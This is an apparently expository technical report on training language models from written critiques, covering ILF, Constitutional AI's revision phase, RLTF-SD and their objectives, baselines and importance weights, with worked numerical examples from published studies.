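# Training language models on written critiques so that they improve without critiques at test time

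## The problem: using a critique in training that will be absent later

Critique-based training methods use written comments on a language model's answers to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A person, a second model or a program examines an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. People who use the finished model usually won't supply such comments, so the training has to turn comments on one answer into better first answers later.

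*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives a small example with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about eight billion weights. The model was asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. Python's `range` stops one short of its second argument, so this list includes n. The critique was "Don't include n." A revised answer that follows the critique would be `return list(range(1, n))`.

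Most programmers would call the first answer correct. The prompt didn't mention leaving out n, so the critique added a requirement that the model could not have inferred from the prompt. Another critique in the same paper is an interpreter's report of a division by zero, with the line number and the input that caused it. A careful model could have avoided that error without help. The model should learn from this report to check denominators in all its future code, whereas "Don't include n" should perhaps change its habits only for this user, or perhaps not at all.

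### Terms

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) define such an exchange formally in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The policy π is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. The policy receives a first prompt x₀ and produces an answer y₀. A feedback provider receives both and returns a critique c₀, a text about what is wrong with that particular answer, why it failed or what it left out. The provider may be a person, another model, the model itself or a program such as a code interpreter. A fixed template then combines x₀, y₀ and c₀ into a longer prompt x₁, often by appending the answer and the critique to the conversation. The policy produces the revised answer y₁ from x₁.

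The feedback-conditioned policy, π(· | x₁), is the model's behaviour on these longer prompts. It has the same weights as π(· | x₀) and differs only in what the prompt contains. Hübotter and colleagues point out that some earlier papers use the phrase differently. In those papers the feedback is a goal. The model learns to write answers that would earn a given comment, and after training its developers put praise in the prompt.

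Privileged information is anything the model sees during training but not at test time. Critiques and worked solutions are both examples, but experiments with worked solutions do not establish what critiques do, because a solution contains the answer, while a critique may contain only a complaint. This report focuses on unaided accuracy, the share of first answers that are correct when no critique is given.

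### How a model learns from examples, scores and other models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a target answer y*, which someone has to supply. The training minimizes −log π(y* | x), which raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the target. Reinforcement learning from a scalar reward needs no target answer. The model samples its own answers, a grader gives each one a number, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. If a grader wanted n left out of the list, the answer above would score 0, but the score would not identify the `+ 1` as the mistake.

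GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common form of such reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of G answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage, the weight with which the update pushes its probability up or down, is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

With four answers and rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Hübotter and colleagues use this version, which omits the normalization in the original method. When all four answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Critiques are attractive for those prompts because a feedback provider can still write something informative about a failed answer.

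Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. A teacher that assigns a probability of 70 percent to one continuation and 25 percent to another gives the student more information than a single correct label would. In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher's prompt contains the privileged information.

Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions lie, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

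$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when p and q agree and grows as they separate, but its value depends on which comes first. Suppose the model has written `range(1, n` and can continue only with ` + 1` or a closing bracket. In this invented example, the student, which doesn't see the critique, gives these continuations probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The teacher, which has "Don't include n" in its prompt, gives them 0.5 each. With the student first, the divergence in natural logarithms is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. With the teacher first, it is about 1.61. The second figure is larger because the logarithms are weighted by the teacher's probabilities, which put half the weight on a continuation the student almost never chooses. Hübotter and colleagues put the student first in their basic formula, while *Self-Supervised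 On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts the teacher first.

### Two objectives

Song and colleagues distinguish two quantities that training might maximize. Let R(x₀, y) be the reward of an answer, always judged against the original prompt, and let H be the number of turns:

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}R(x_0,y_h)\Big]\qquad\qquad J_{\text{single}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_0)}\big[R(x_0,y)\big]$$

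The first quantity is the expected reward summed over all turns, where the model receives a critique before every turn except the first. The second is the expected reward of the first answer alone, which equals unaided accuracy when rewards are 0 or 1.

Training can raise J_multi without raising J_single. With two turns, J_multi is J_single plus the expected reward of the revised answer, and the critique affects only that added term. Suppose a policy answers correctly 20 percent of the time at first and 50 percent of the time after a critique. If training raises the second figure to 90 percent, J_multi rises from 0.7 to 1.1, but accuracy without a critique stays at 20 percent. The model has become better at following critiques, which doesn't help users who don't write them. Song and colleagues add that J_multi would remain well defined if meaningless tokens replaced every critique, so a policy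 can raise it while ignoring what the critiques contain.

The gap widens when the exchange ends as soon as an answer is correct, as it does in most of their experiments. If p₀ is the chance that the first answer is correct and p₁ is the chance that a revision succeeds after a failure, the expected sum of rewards is p₀ + (1 − p₀)p₁. An increase in p₀ therefore raises the sum by only 1 − p₁ times as much. With p₁ at 0.9, raising unaided accuracy from 20 to 50 percent raises the sum from 0.92 to 0.95. The better the model gets at revising, the less the objective rewards being right the first time, unless the designers discount later rewards.

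Improvement on one turn can still carry over to the other because both use the same weights. Song and colleagues trained a Llama model with GRPO on each objective and found similar first-answer scores on most tasks (0.373 and 0.352 on the logic puzzle Knights and Knaves). On another puzzle, Binary Matrix, the score was 0.125 with the single-turn objective and 0.950 with the multi-turn objective. So the transfer sometimes happens and can be large, but nothing in J_multi guarantees it.

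Some critiques can remain available at test time. A coding assistant that can run its own program gets the same error messages in use as in training, and Song and colleagues treat such cases separately for that reason. Developers may still withhold these critiques to save time or to test what the model has learned. Comments from people, however, are usually unavailable at test time.

### Two neighbouring uses of feedback

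*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides methods by when a comment takes effect. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, has a model criticize its own draft and rewrite it. Reflexion, from the same year, stores written reflections on past attempts for an agent to read before it tries again. Both can improve the current answer, but neither changes the model's weights, so without the critique or stored notes the model performs as it did before.

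Results from such revision loops also overstate what critiques contribute. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compares outside critiques, critiques by the model itself and retries without guidance. Self-written critiques added little beyond the retries, and only the strongest outside feedback providers produced substantially larger gains. A set of successful revisions collected for training may therefore include many that a second attempt would have produced anyway, and these reflect extra sampling more than anything in the critiques.

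Training on preference labels does change the weights, but the labels leave out the text of the critique. A person or a model compares two answers and marks the better one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Tayal and colleagues place methods on a scale of compression, with preference labels at the most compressed end and methods that keep the whole critique at the other. In the example, the label would record only that `range(1, n)` was better than `range(1, n + 1)`. The reason could equally be that the code is shorter or that it excludes n.

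### Origins

The idea of learning from a teacher whose explanations are unavailable at test time is older than language models. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, described a teacher who supplements each training example with information of the kind found in "explanations, comments, comparisons". Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, replace the usual training pairs (x, y), an input and its label, with triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is extra information available only during training. In their medical example, x is a biopsy image, y is the diagnosis and x* is a pathologist's written report. The learned rule has to work from the image alone, because a surgeon in the middle of an operation cannot wait for the report.

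Vapnik and Izmailov expect a benefit because of how quickly error bounds shrink as the number of examples, ℓ, grows. The bound falls in proportion to 1/ℓ when the classifier can separate the examples without mistakes, but only in proportion to 1/√ℓ when it cannot. Precision that requires 320 examples at the faster rate requires 100,000 at the slower one. An ideal teacher could restore the faster rate by revealing how badly the best possible rule would miss each example. No real teacher knows the size of those errors, so Vapnik and Izmailov propose using explanations instead, hoping that a simple function of the explanation, x*, can approximate those errors.

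*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) points out that a classifier trained only on privileged data is useless at test time, when those data are missing. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem with distillation in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*. They trained a teacher on the privileged data x* and the labels, recorded the probabilities it gave to each class, and trained a student that sees only the ordinary input x to match a mixture of those probabilities and the true labels. Their analysis shows a benefit if the student learns faster from the teacher's probabilities than from the labels, a condition they think holds generally but do not prove.

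Self-distillation with critiques has the same structure, with one network as both teacher and student and the critique as the privileged text. Unlike a pathologist's report, which describes the input and can be written before training starts, a critique is about an answer the model has just given. Old critiques therefore stop matching the model's answers as the model changes.

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) uses critiques in this narrower sense. Weston built question-answering tasks from short stories ("Mary went to the hallway"), with ten forms of supervision that ranged from a bare "No, that's incorrect" to hints, supporting facts and full corrections. The answers in the training dialogues came from a fixed source that was right 50, 10 or 1 percent of the time. Weston's method, forward prediction, trains a small neural network to predict the teacher's reply. The network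 assigns weights to the candidate answers, adds a marker to the one the learner gave, and uses the result to predict the reply. It can predict whether praise or a correction will follow only by putting most of the weight on the true answer. After training, Weston removed the prediction layers, and the remaining network could answer questions without a teacher.

Forward prediction without reward reached 100, 98 and 99 percent accuracy at the three levels of answer quality when the replies included the right answer. Imitating only the rewarded answers gave 20, 22 and 29 percent, because there were none to imitate. When the teacher only told the learner whether it was right or wrong, forward prediction fell to 93, 54 and 30 percent. On a larger set of questions about films, again without reward, it reached 60, 53 and 58 percent, compared with 80 percent for a network that copied an expert. The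 replies were templated and the answers were short and picked from a list, which is very different from critiquing an essay or a proof. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) applied forward prediction to online learning, where the model keeps updating as replies arrive, and found that the model could collapse into giving the same output every time if one kind of reply dominated.

### From critique to training target

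Current methods differ mainly in which part of the exchange they train on. For the function that should leave out n, the options are these:

- Fine-tune the model to write `range(1, n)` in response to the original prompt, with the critique removed.
- Score the revised answer and use it in reinforcement learning on the original prompt, so that revisions count according to their reward.
- Keep the first answer, recompute the probability of each of its tokens with the critique in view, and move the unaided policy towards those probabilities.
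- Train the model to produce the words "Don't include n" when it sees the flawed answer, as Weston's network predicted its teacher's replies. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports that agents fine-tuned on critiques as well as corrected actions did better in every setting tested than agents fine-tuned on the corrected actions alone.
- Restate the critique as a rule about ranges, and train the model to follow it on the prompts where it applies and to ignore it on the rest.

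## Fine-tuning on answers revised after a critique

The simplest option trains the model to give the revised answer to the original prompt. The best-known method is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). Scheurer, Campos and colleagues first tried it on summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). They named the method and justified it mathematically in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), and a companion study applied it to code the same year.

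### One round of ILF

For each prompt x in the training set, a round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer y₀.
2. A person writes a critique c of that answer.
3. A reviser, which is a model with x, y₀ and c in its prompt, writes N revised answers.
4. A scoring function R picks the best of them, y₁*.
5. The pair (x, y₁*) goes into a dataset, without y₀ or c.

Supervised fine-tuning on this dataset then minimizes

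$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1^*\mid x)\big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights. The reviser can be the policy itself or a separate model, and developers can repeat the round with the fine-tuned policy.

In one example from the code study, the task was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three entries. According to the critique, the program should have ignored negative numbers and zero, and the revision added a line that filters them out before sorting. The training pair is the original task and the corrected program, so the policy is trained to write the filter without an explanation of why it is needed.

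### The objective as a KL divergence

The derivation starts from an ideal distribution over answers, in which better answers are more probable:

$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\beta R(x,y)\big)$$

A larger β concentrates the probability on the answers with the highest reward. The aim is to bring the policy close to this target, and the divergence between them splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\log p^*(y\mid x)-\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

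Only the second sum depends on θ. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from p*.

Nobody can draw from p* directly, because that would require scoring every possible text. Scheurer and colleagues use importance sampling instead: they draw answers from another distribution, q, and weight each one by p*/q. In ILF, q is the whole process of answering, critiquing and revising:

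$$q(y_1\mid x)=\sum_{y_0,\,c}\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y_0)\;\pi_{\text{rev}}(y_1\mid x,y_0,c)$$

Computing the weights would require q, which is a sum over every possible first answer and every possible critique. The derivation avoids this by assuming that q is the same for all sampled revisions, so the weights depend only on exp(βR). Suppose five revisions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The best one gets 26 percent of the total weight when β is 1 and 70 percent when β is 10. ILF lets β go to infinity, which gives the best revision all the weight and leaves the simple loss above.

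The critique appears only in q. It makes good answers easier to find but does not change the target. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper that combines the two 2023 studies, describes the critique's role in much the same way. Equally good answers from any other source would serve the objective just as well.

The approximations also fail to correct for how often the reviser writes each revision. It writes some much more often than others, and correct weights would count the common ones less. The derivation also does not support Scheurer and colleagues' claim that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, learns a diverse set of good answers, because in the limit they take, the target puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

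### The Bayesian reading

An appendix to the 2023 summarization paper reaches the same procedure by another route. Let I = 1 mean that an answer is of high quality. The goal is to raise the probability that the policy's answer to x is good, and for any distribution q the logarithm of that probability has a lower bound:

$$\log p_\theta(I=1\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_{y_1} q(y_1\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;p(I=1\mid x,y_1)}{q(y_1\mid x)}$$

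Expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure, raises this bound by updating q and θ in turn. With θ fixed, the best q is the posterior, which is the policy's distribution reweighted by how likely each answer is to be good. The prior is the policy before the update, and the evidence is the statement "this answer is good". Scheurer and colleagues treat the revisions selected in ILF as approximate samples from the posterior. With q fixed, improving θ amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those samples. They use this reading to connect ILF with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because earlier work had also interpreted reward maximization with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference.

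If q were the exact posterior, a round could never make good answers less likely. ILF does not guarantee this, because its argument that revisions improve on first answers assumes that the critiques are informative and that the reviser follows them. A critique can also lead the reviser to an answer that the prior almost rules out, and a posterior would give such an answer little probability. The Bayesian account therefore fits worst for the revisions from which the policy learns the most.

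### Two studies of summarization

ILF needs a reviser that can follow a critique, and in 2022 few models could. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability by asking models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time, while the version with 6.7 billion did so 8.7 percent of the time.

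They then had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarize 100 Reddit posts. The researchers wrote the critiques themselves, and InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions for each. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that can be compared, selected the revision most similar to the critique. They fine-tuned GPT-3 because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for InstructGPT.

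On 100 new posts, human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' 51 percent of the time. The figure was 44 percent for GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries and 19 percent for GPT-3 without fine-tuning. So most of the improvement came from imitating a model that was already better at following instructions. The remaining seven points are not much larger than each figure's standard error of about five points.

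For the 2023 study, hired annotators wrote 5,000 critiques, each about the most important shortcoming of a summary. InstructGPT wrote five revisions per critique. Choosing the revision most similar to the critique no longer worked, because evaluators preferred that revision to a randomly chosen one only 48.3 percent of the time. The researchers instead asked InstructGPT, in five wordings, whether each revision incorporated the critique, and chose the one with the highest average probability of "Yes". Evaluators preferred that choice to a random one 56 percent of the time. They preferred the longest revision to a random one 65 percent of the time, so they apparently liked longer summaries, and some of the selection step's benefit may come from choosing longer revisions.

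The annotators also wrote their own summaries, which were much better than the Reddit users' and became the new standard of comparison. After GPT-3 was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, evaluators preferred its summaries to the annotators' 31.3 percent of the time if the examples were revisions, 28.9 percent if they were human-written summaries and 27.3 percent if they were unrevised summaries. The standard error was 1.7 points in each case. In a separate evaluation, the figures were 36.0 percent for revisions and 35.4 percent for human-written summaries, so revisions had little advantage.

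With only 100 critiques, ILF did no better than fine-tuning on unrevised summaries, and both did worse than InstructGPT itself. The encouraging 2022 result was therefore not repeated when many different people wrote the critiques. Scheurer and colleagues list several possible reasons. One is that the researchers had written the earlier critiques themselves and had often stated what the improved summary should contain.

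They also measured how much the critiques contributed to the revisions before any fine-tuning. Evaluators preferred revisions to the first summaries by these margins:

| How InstructGPT revised | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With a critique, random choice of revision | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

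About half of the improvement over 50 percent, which would be an even match, came from asking for a rewrite, and only about a quarter came from the critique. The critique had a larger effect on whether the revision fixed the fault that the critique named. None of the fine-tuned models in the comparison was trained on revisions written without critiques, so the experiment does not show how much the critiques contributed to the final model.

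Preference labels gave better results but required more computation per answer. A reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons picked the best of 64 InstructGPT summaries for each test post, and evaluators preferred its picks to the human summaries 45.1 percent of the time. Sampling the 64 summaries from the ILF model instead raised this to 50.8 percent, so the labels and critiques evidently supplied partly different information.

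Repeating the round brought mixed results. After three rounds with 100 new critiques each, the policy only tied with one trained on 300 first-round revisions, winning 50.9 percent of comparisons. A model trained from scratch on the pooled revisions of all three rounds won 55.6 percent of its comparisons. The researchers suspect that continued fine-tuning made the policy forget earlier rounds, although pooling did not help with only 200 examples.

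### Code, with unit tests as the filter

Selection is more reliable for code because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on MBPP, a benchmark of 974 beginner-level Python problems. The model wrote 30 programs per problem. For each of the 321 problems on which all 30 failed, annotators chose a program that looked easy to fix, wrote a critique of it and made the smallest repair that passed the tests.

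At first, only 2 percent of the model's revisions based on these critiques passed, compared with 0.4 percent when the researchers paired programs with critiques of other programs. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model as a reviser, using the critiques and human repairs for 44 problems. The reviser's pass rate on 128 other problems was 19 percent, and with 30 attempts per problem it solved 78 of them, or 61 percent. They then trained the policy on one passing revision for each of these 78 problems.

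Keeping only the revisions that pass is a form of rejection sampling, which is a special case of a reinforcement-learning objective. The researchers tested the policy on 100 problems. In the table, pass@1 is unaided accuracy, the chance that a single program passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten programs does.

| Fine-tuning data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
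| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Annotators' repairs | 33% | 68% |
| The reviser's repairs (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's repairs after its own critiques (best version) | 25% | 59% |

The abstract of the 2024 paper reports a gain from 22 to 36 percent, measured from the model fine-tuned on MBPP's solutions. Measured from the original model, the gain is from 26 to 36 percent. Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques, 44 for the reviser and 78 for the policy, but they leave out those for the 50 problems on which every revision failed. The method needed 172 critiques in total, 44 of which came with a human-written repair.

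### Why human-written answers were not better training data

MBPP's solutions are correct, yet fine-tuning on them lowered pass@1 by four points. Chen and colleagues suspect that these programs are too unlike what the model normally writes. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity exceeded 100 for more of MBPP's solutions than of the repairs written by annotators or by the reviser.

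People wrote both the annotators' repairs and MBPP's solutions, but the repairs change only a few lines of a program the model had written. Fine-tuning on these repairs led to 33 percent accuracy, 11 points more than fine-tuning on MBPP's solutions. Accuracy was another three points higher with the reviser's repairs, but that difference is too small to interpret on a test of 100 problems. The training answers' resemblance to the model's own writing seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote them.

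The summaries fit the same explanation. GPT-3's average negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text, was 1.19 on the unrevised summaries, 1.37 on the revised ones and 1.61 on the human-written ones. A revision keeps much of the model's phrasing and changes the parts that were criticized.

Another argument for ILF is that criticizing an answer takes less work than writing a good one. For short summaries, annotators took an average of 183 seconds to write a critique, only slightly less than the 196 seconds they took to write an ideal summary. The difference could be larger for long programs or proofs, but these studies used only short outputs, and Chen and colleagues leave longer ones to future work.

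### Constitutional AI

If a model can critique its own answers, hired annotators are unnecessary. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used such critiques to make an assistant less harmful. The critiques follow a "constitution", a list of about ten principles in plain language. The method has a supervised phase and a reinforcement-learning phase, and only the supervised phase trains on revised answers.

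The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful and with prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. For instance, when a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Given another instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the plan and mentions the legal risk.

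The researchers repeat the critique and revision several times, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts and the final revisions, leaving out the principles and critiques. This resembles context distillation, which trains a model to behave without an instruction the way it behaved with one. The phase is meant to bring the model's answers closer to the desired behaviour so that the later reinforcement learning needs less exploration.

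Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking models to revise their answers directly. They say in their introduction that critiques improved harmlessness, but their detailed results show that critiques raised the harmlessness scores of small models and made no noticeable difference for large ones. The scores came from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. When they read samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were still usually less harmful than the first answers. They kept the critiques mainly because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

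The result is less surprising for this task than it would be for code. The instruction to rewrite already names the kind of content to remove, so a capable model's own critique adds little. An annotator who points out that a program mishandles zero adds information that is not in the instruction to revise. Constitutional AI is therefore good evidence that training on revisions can change a model's behaviour, but weak evidence that the critiques cause the change.

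### What the training set leaves out

ILF learns only from revisions that succeed. In the code study, the 50 problems without a passing revision contributed no training data for the policy, even though the researchers had checked each problem's critique for correctness. These were presumably the harder problems. The reviser's pass rate also fell as critiques addressed more bugs, so the filter favours simple mistakes. The annotators had already skewed the sample toward easier cases by choosing programs that needed little repair.

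Without unit tests, the selection step can favour revisions that follow a mistaken critique. The judge in the summarization study, for example, was asked whether the revision followed the critique. If a critique wrongly said "Don't include n", such a judge would favour `range(1, n)`, and fine-tuning would then teach the policy to leave out n even without a critique.

The training set omits the first answer as well as the critique. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the revised answer, and the original mistake becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. When a program is repaired with as few changes as possible, most of its tokens match the failed version, so the loss applies mainly to tokens that were already correct.

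The reviser also responds to a longer prompt than the one the policy learns to answer. *FBOS-RL* (2026) criticizes earlier work for ignoring this shift, which biases the gradients. To raise the expected reward of unaided answers, the gradient should be an average over the answers that the policy gives to x. ILF instead averages over answers to the longer prompt and gives each selected one the same weight. This makes the revisions more likely but does not necessarily make unaided answers more accurate. For example, training on MBPP's solutions made the model less accurate, even though those programs were correct.

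The same shift also makes ILF useful. CodeGen-Mono had failed all 30 attempts at each of ILF's training problems, so GRPO could not have learned from those attempts. A good revision has to be one the policy would rarely write, but not so different from its usual output that training on it does more harm than good.

A revised answer can contain traces of the critique. A reviser might begin with "You're right, I forgot the dates." If this opening stays in the target answer after the critique is removed from the prompt, the policy learns to apologize for a draft the user never saw. Revised code can have the same problem, such as a comment that the function "now skips zeros as requested", and unit tests don't catch it. A judge that checks whether the revision followed the critique may even give a higher score to an answer that announces the correction. Conversational answers have much more room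 for such remarks than summaries of at most 48 tokens or minimal code repairs.

### Recent versions

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, Salemi and Zamani (2025) also fine-tune on revised answers, but they select the critiques instead of the revisions. Their method, VAC, trains a separate feedback model alongside the policy. The feedback model writes several critiques of the same answer, the policy revises the answer once for each critique, and a metric scores the revisions against what the user wanted. The critique that led to the highest-scoring revision becomes a training example for the feedback model. The updated feedback model then writes a new critique of each answer, and the policy learns from all the resulting revisions, including poor ones.

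This avoids discarding difficult prompts, but it makes the critiques depend more on information the policy lacks. The feedback model receives the user's account of what they wanted to know, while the policy receives only the question and documents from the user's history. Some of a revision's content may therefore be impossible to infer from the policy's prompt.

Salemi and Zamani report that VAC scored 6.0 percent higher than reinforcement learning with scalar rewards on LaMP-QA, a benchmark of personalized questions. VAC also scored 3.6 percent higher than the best competing personalized method and answered 1.9 times as fast. Human evaluators preferred its answers in 44 percent of cases and those of the leading earlier method in 23 percent, with ties in the rest. Fine-tuning on revisions can therefore still compete with scalar rewards on questions that have no single correct answer. The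 comparison does not include the self-distillation methods of 2026, which came later.

Newer models may also need less help with revising. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains agents with written evaluations of their actions and distills the improved actions into the policy. In its experiments, explicitly training the reviser with reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains and made training much more expensive. The older CodeGen-Mono was almost useless as a reviser until Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it.

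*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses learning from revised answers as one part of a larger objective. The policy writes a group of drafts for each prompt, a judge gives each draft a reward and a critique, and the policy then revises each draft. The policy learns from these revisions without the critiques in its prompt, as in ILF, while a separate GRPO term trains it to revise better when it is given a critique.

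## Reinforcement learning from revised answers

ILF trains the model to imitate only the revisions that pass a filter. RLTF-SD (Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback with Self Distillation) instead trains on every revision, making each one more or less probable depending on its reward. Song and colleagues proposed the method in February 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted their paper the same year.

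### One update

For each prompt x₀, the policy writes N first answers, gets a critique of each one and writes one revision per critique. A grader scores all the answers against x₀. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each revision y₁ given x₀ alone, and its gradient is

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)}\big[A(x_0,y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\big]$$

The policy samples the revision from a prompt that includes the critique, but the gradient changes the revision's probability given x₀ alone, which is the only prompt a user will send. The advantage A determines whether that probability rises or falls, and by how much.

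If A is just the reward, 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong revisions drop out:

$$g_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)}\big[R(x_0,y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\big]$$

This is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on correct revisions. ILF does this fine-tuning for code, using unit tests as the filter. In RLTF-SD, the advantage can also be negative, so the policy learns to avoid failed revisions. RLTF-SD also collects new answers and critiques after each update, whereas a round of ILF trains on a fixed dataset.

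The full algorithm adds ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns. One term trains the first answers given x₀, and another trains the revised answers given x₁, so the policy keeps getting better at revising while it learns to do without critiques. The revision prompt includes an instruction to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the critique nor the earlier attempt. This should prevent the apologies that can harm fine-tuning on revised answers.

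### Which average to subtract

Let r₀ be the reward of a first answer and r₁ the reward of its revision, with group averages m₀ and m₁. Following GRPO, the obvious baseline, or amount to subtract from each revision's reward, is the revisions' own average:

$$A=r_1-m_1$$

This choice works badly when the critiques work well. If every revision in a group is correct, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero. When each revision succeeds independently with probability p₁, the chance that all N rewards are the same is

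$$p_1^N+(1-p_1)^N$$

With a success rate of 0.95 and groups of eight, about 66 percent of groups give no update. At a success rate of 0.99, 92 percent give none. The term that should improve first answers has then almost disappeared, though the policy may still be getting most of them wrong.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first answers:

$$A=r_1-m_0$$

Suppose two of eight first answers and all eight revisions are correct. The first formula gives every revision an advantage of zero, and the second gives each one 0.75. Under the second formula, a correct revision's advantage shrinks as the first answers improve and reaches zero only when all of them are correct.

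They also considered comparing each revision's reward with that of its own first answer. A single reward varies more than an average of eight, so this usually makes the updates noisier. It also gives a correct revision no credit when its first answer was also correct, even on a prompt where the policy usually fails.

The new baseline does more than keep the signal alive. Let p₀ be the success rate of first answers on a prompt, and treat the group average as equal to p₀. The expected update then splits into two parts:

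$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-p_0)\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-p_1)\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\big]+(p_1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\big]$$

The first part favours better revisions over worse ones. The second is the gradient of fine-tuning on all the revisions, right or wrong, weighted by how much the critiques raise the success rate. If critiques raise it from 0.25 to 0.95, the weight is 0.7. If they lower it, the weight is negative and the second part moves the policy away from the revisions.

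When no first answer in a group is correct, the baseline is zero and this update is identical to fine-tuning on correct revisions. This happens often early in training. The Llama model in the experiments below began with 5.8 percent accuracy on one type of puzzle. If all puzzles of that type were equally hard, about 62 percent of groups of eight would contain no correct first answer. On the hardest prompts, RLTF-SD's distillation term therefore matches ILF until the model starts to answer correctly without a critique.

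### Importance weights

As in ILF, the gradient is biased because the revisions come from the longer prompt. Importance weights, w(y) = π(y | x₀)/π(y | x₁), would correct this:

$$\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x_1)\,w(y)\,R(x_0,y)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x_0)\,R(x_0,y)=J_{\text{single}}(\pi)$$

The denominator cancels the policy's probability of sampling the revision, provided that the reviser can produce every answer the unaided policy can. With these weights, the first-answer baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The revised-answer baseline only multiplies it by 1 − 1/N, which has little practical effect.

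The difficulty is the variance. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a whole answer is a product of one ratio per token:

$$w(y)=w_1\,w_2\cdots w_T,\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_0,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x_1,y_{<t})}$$

The variance of the gradient depends on the average of w(y)². Suppose the ratios are independent and the average squared ratio is 1.01 at every token. Over 1,000 tokens, the average of w(y)² is then 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

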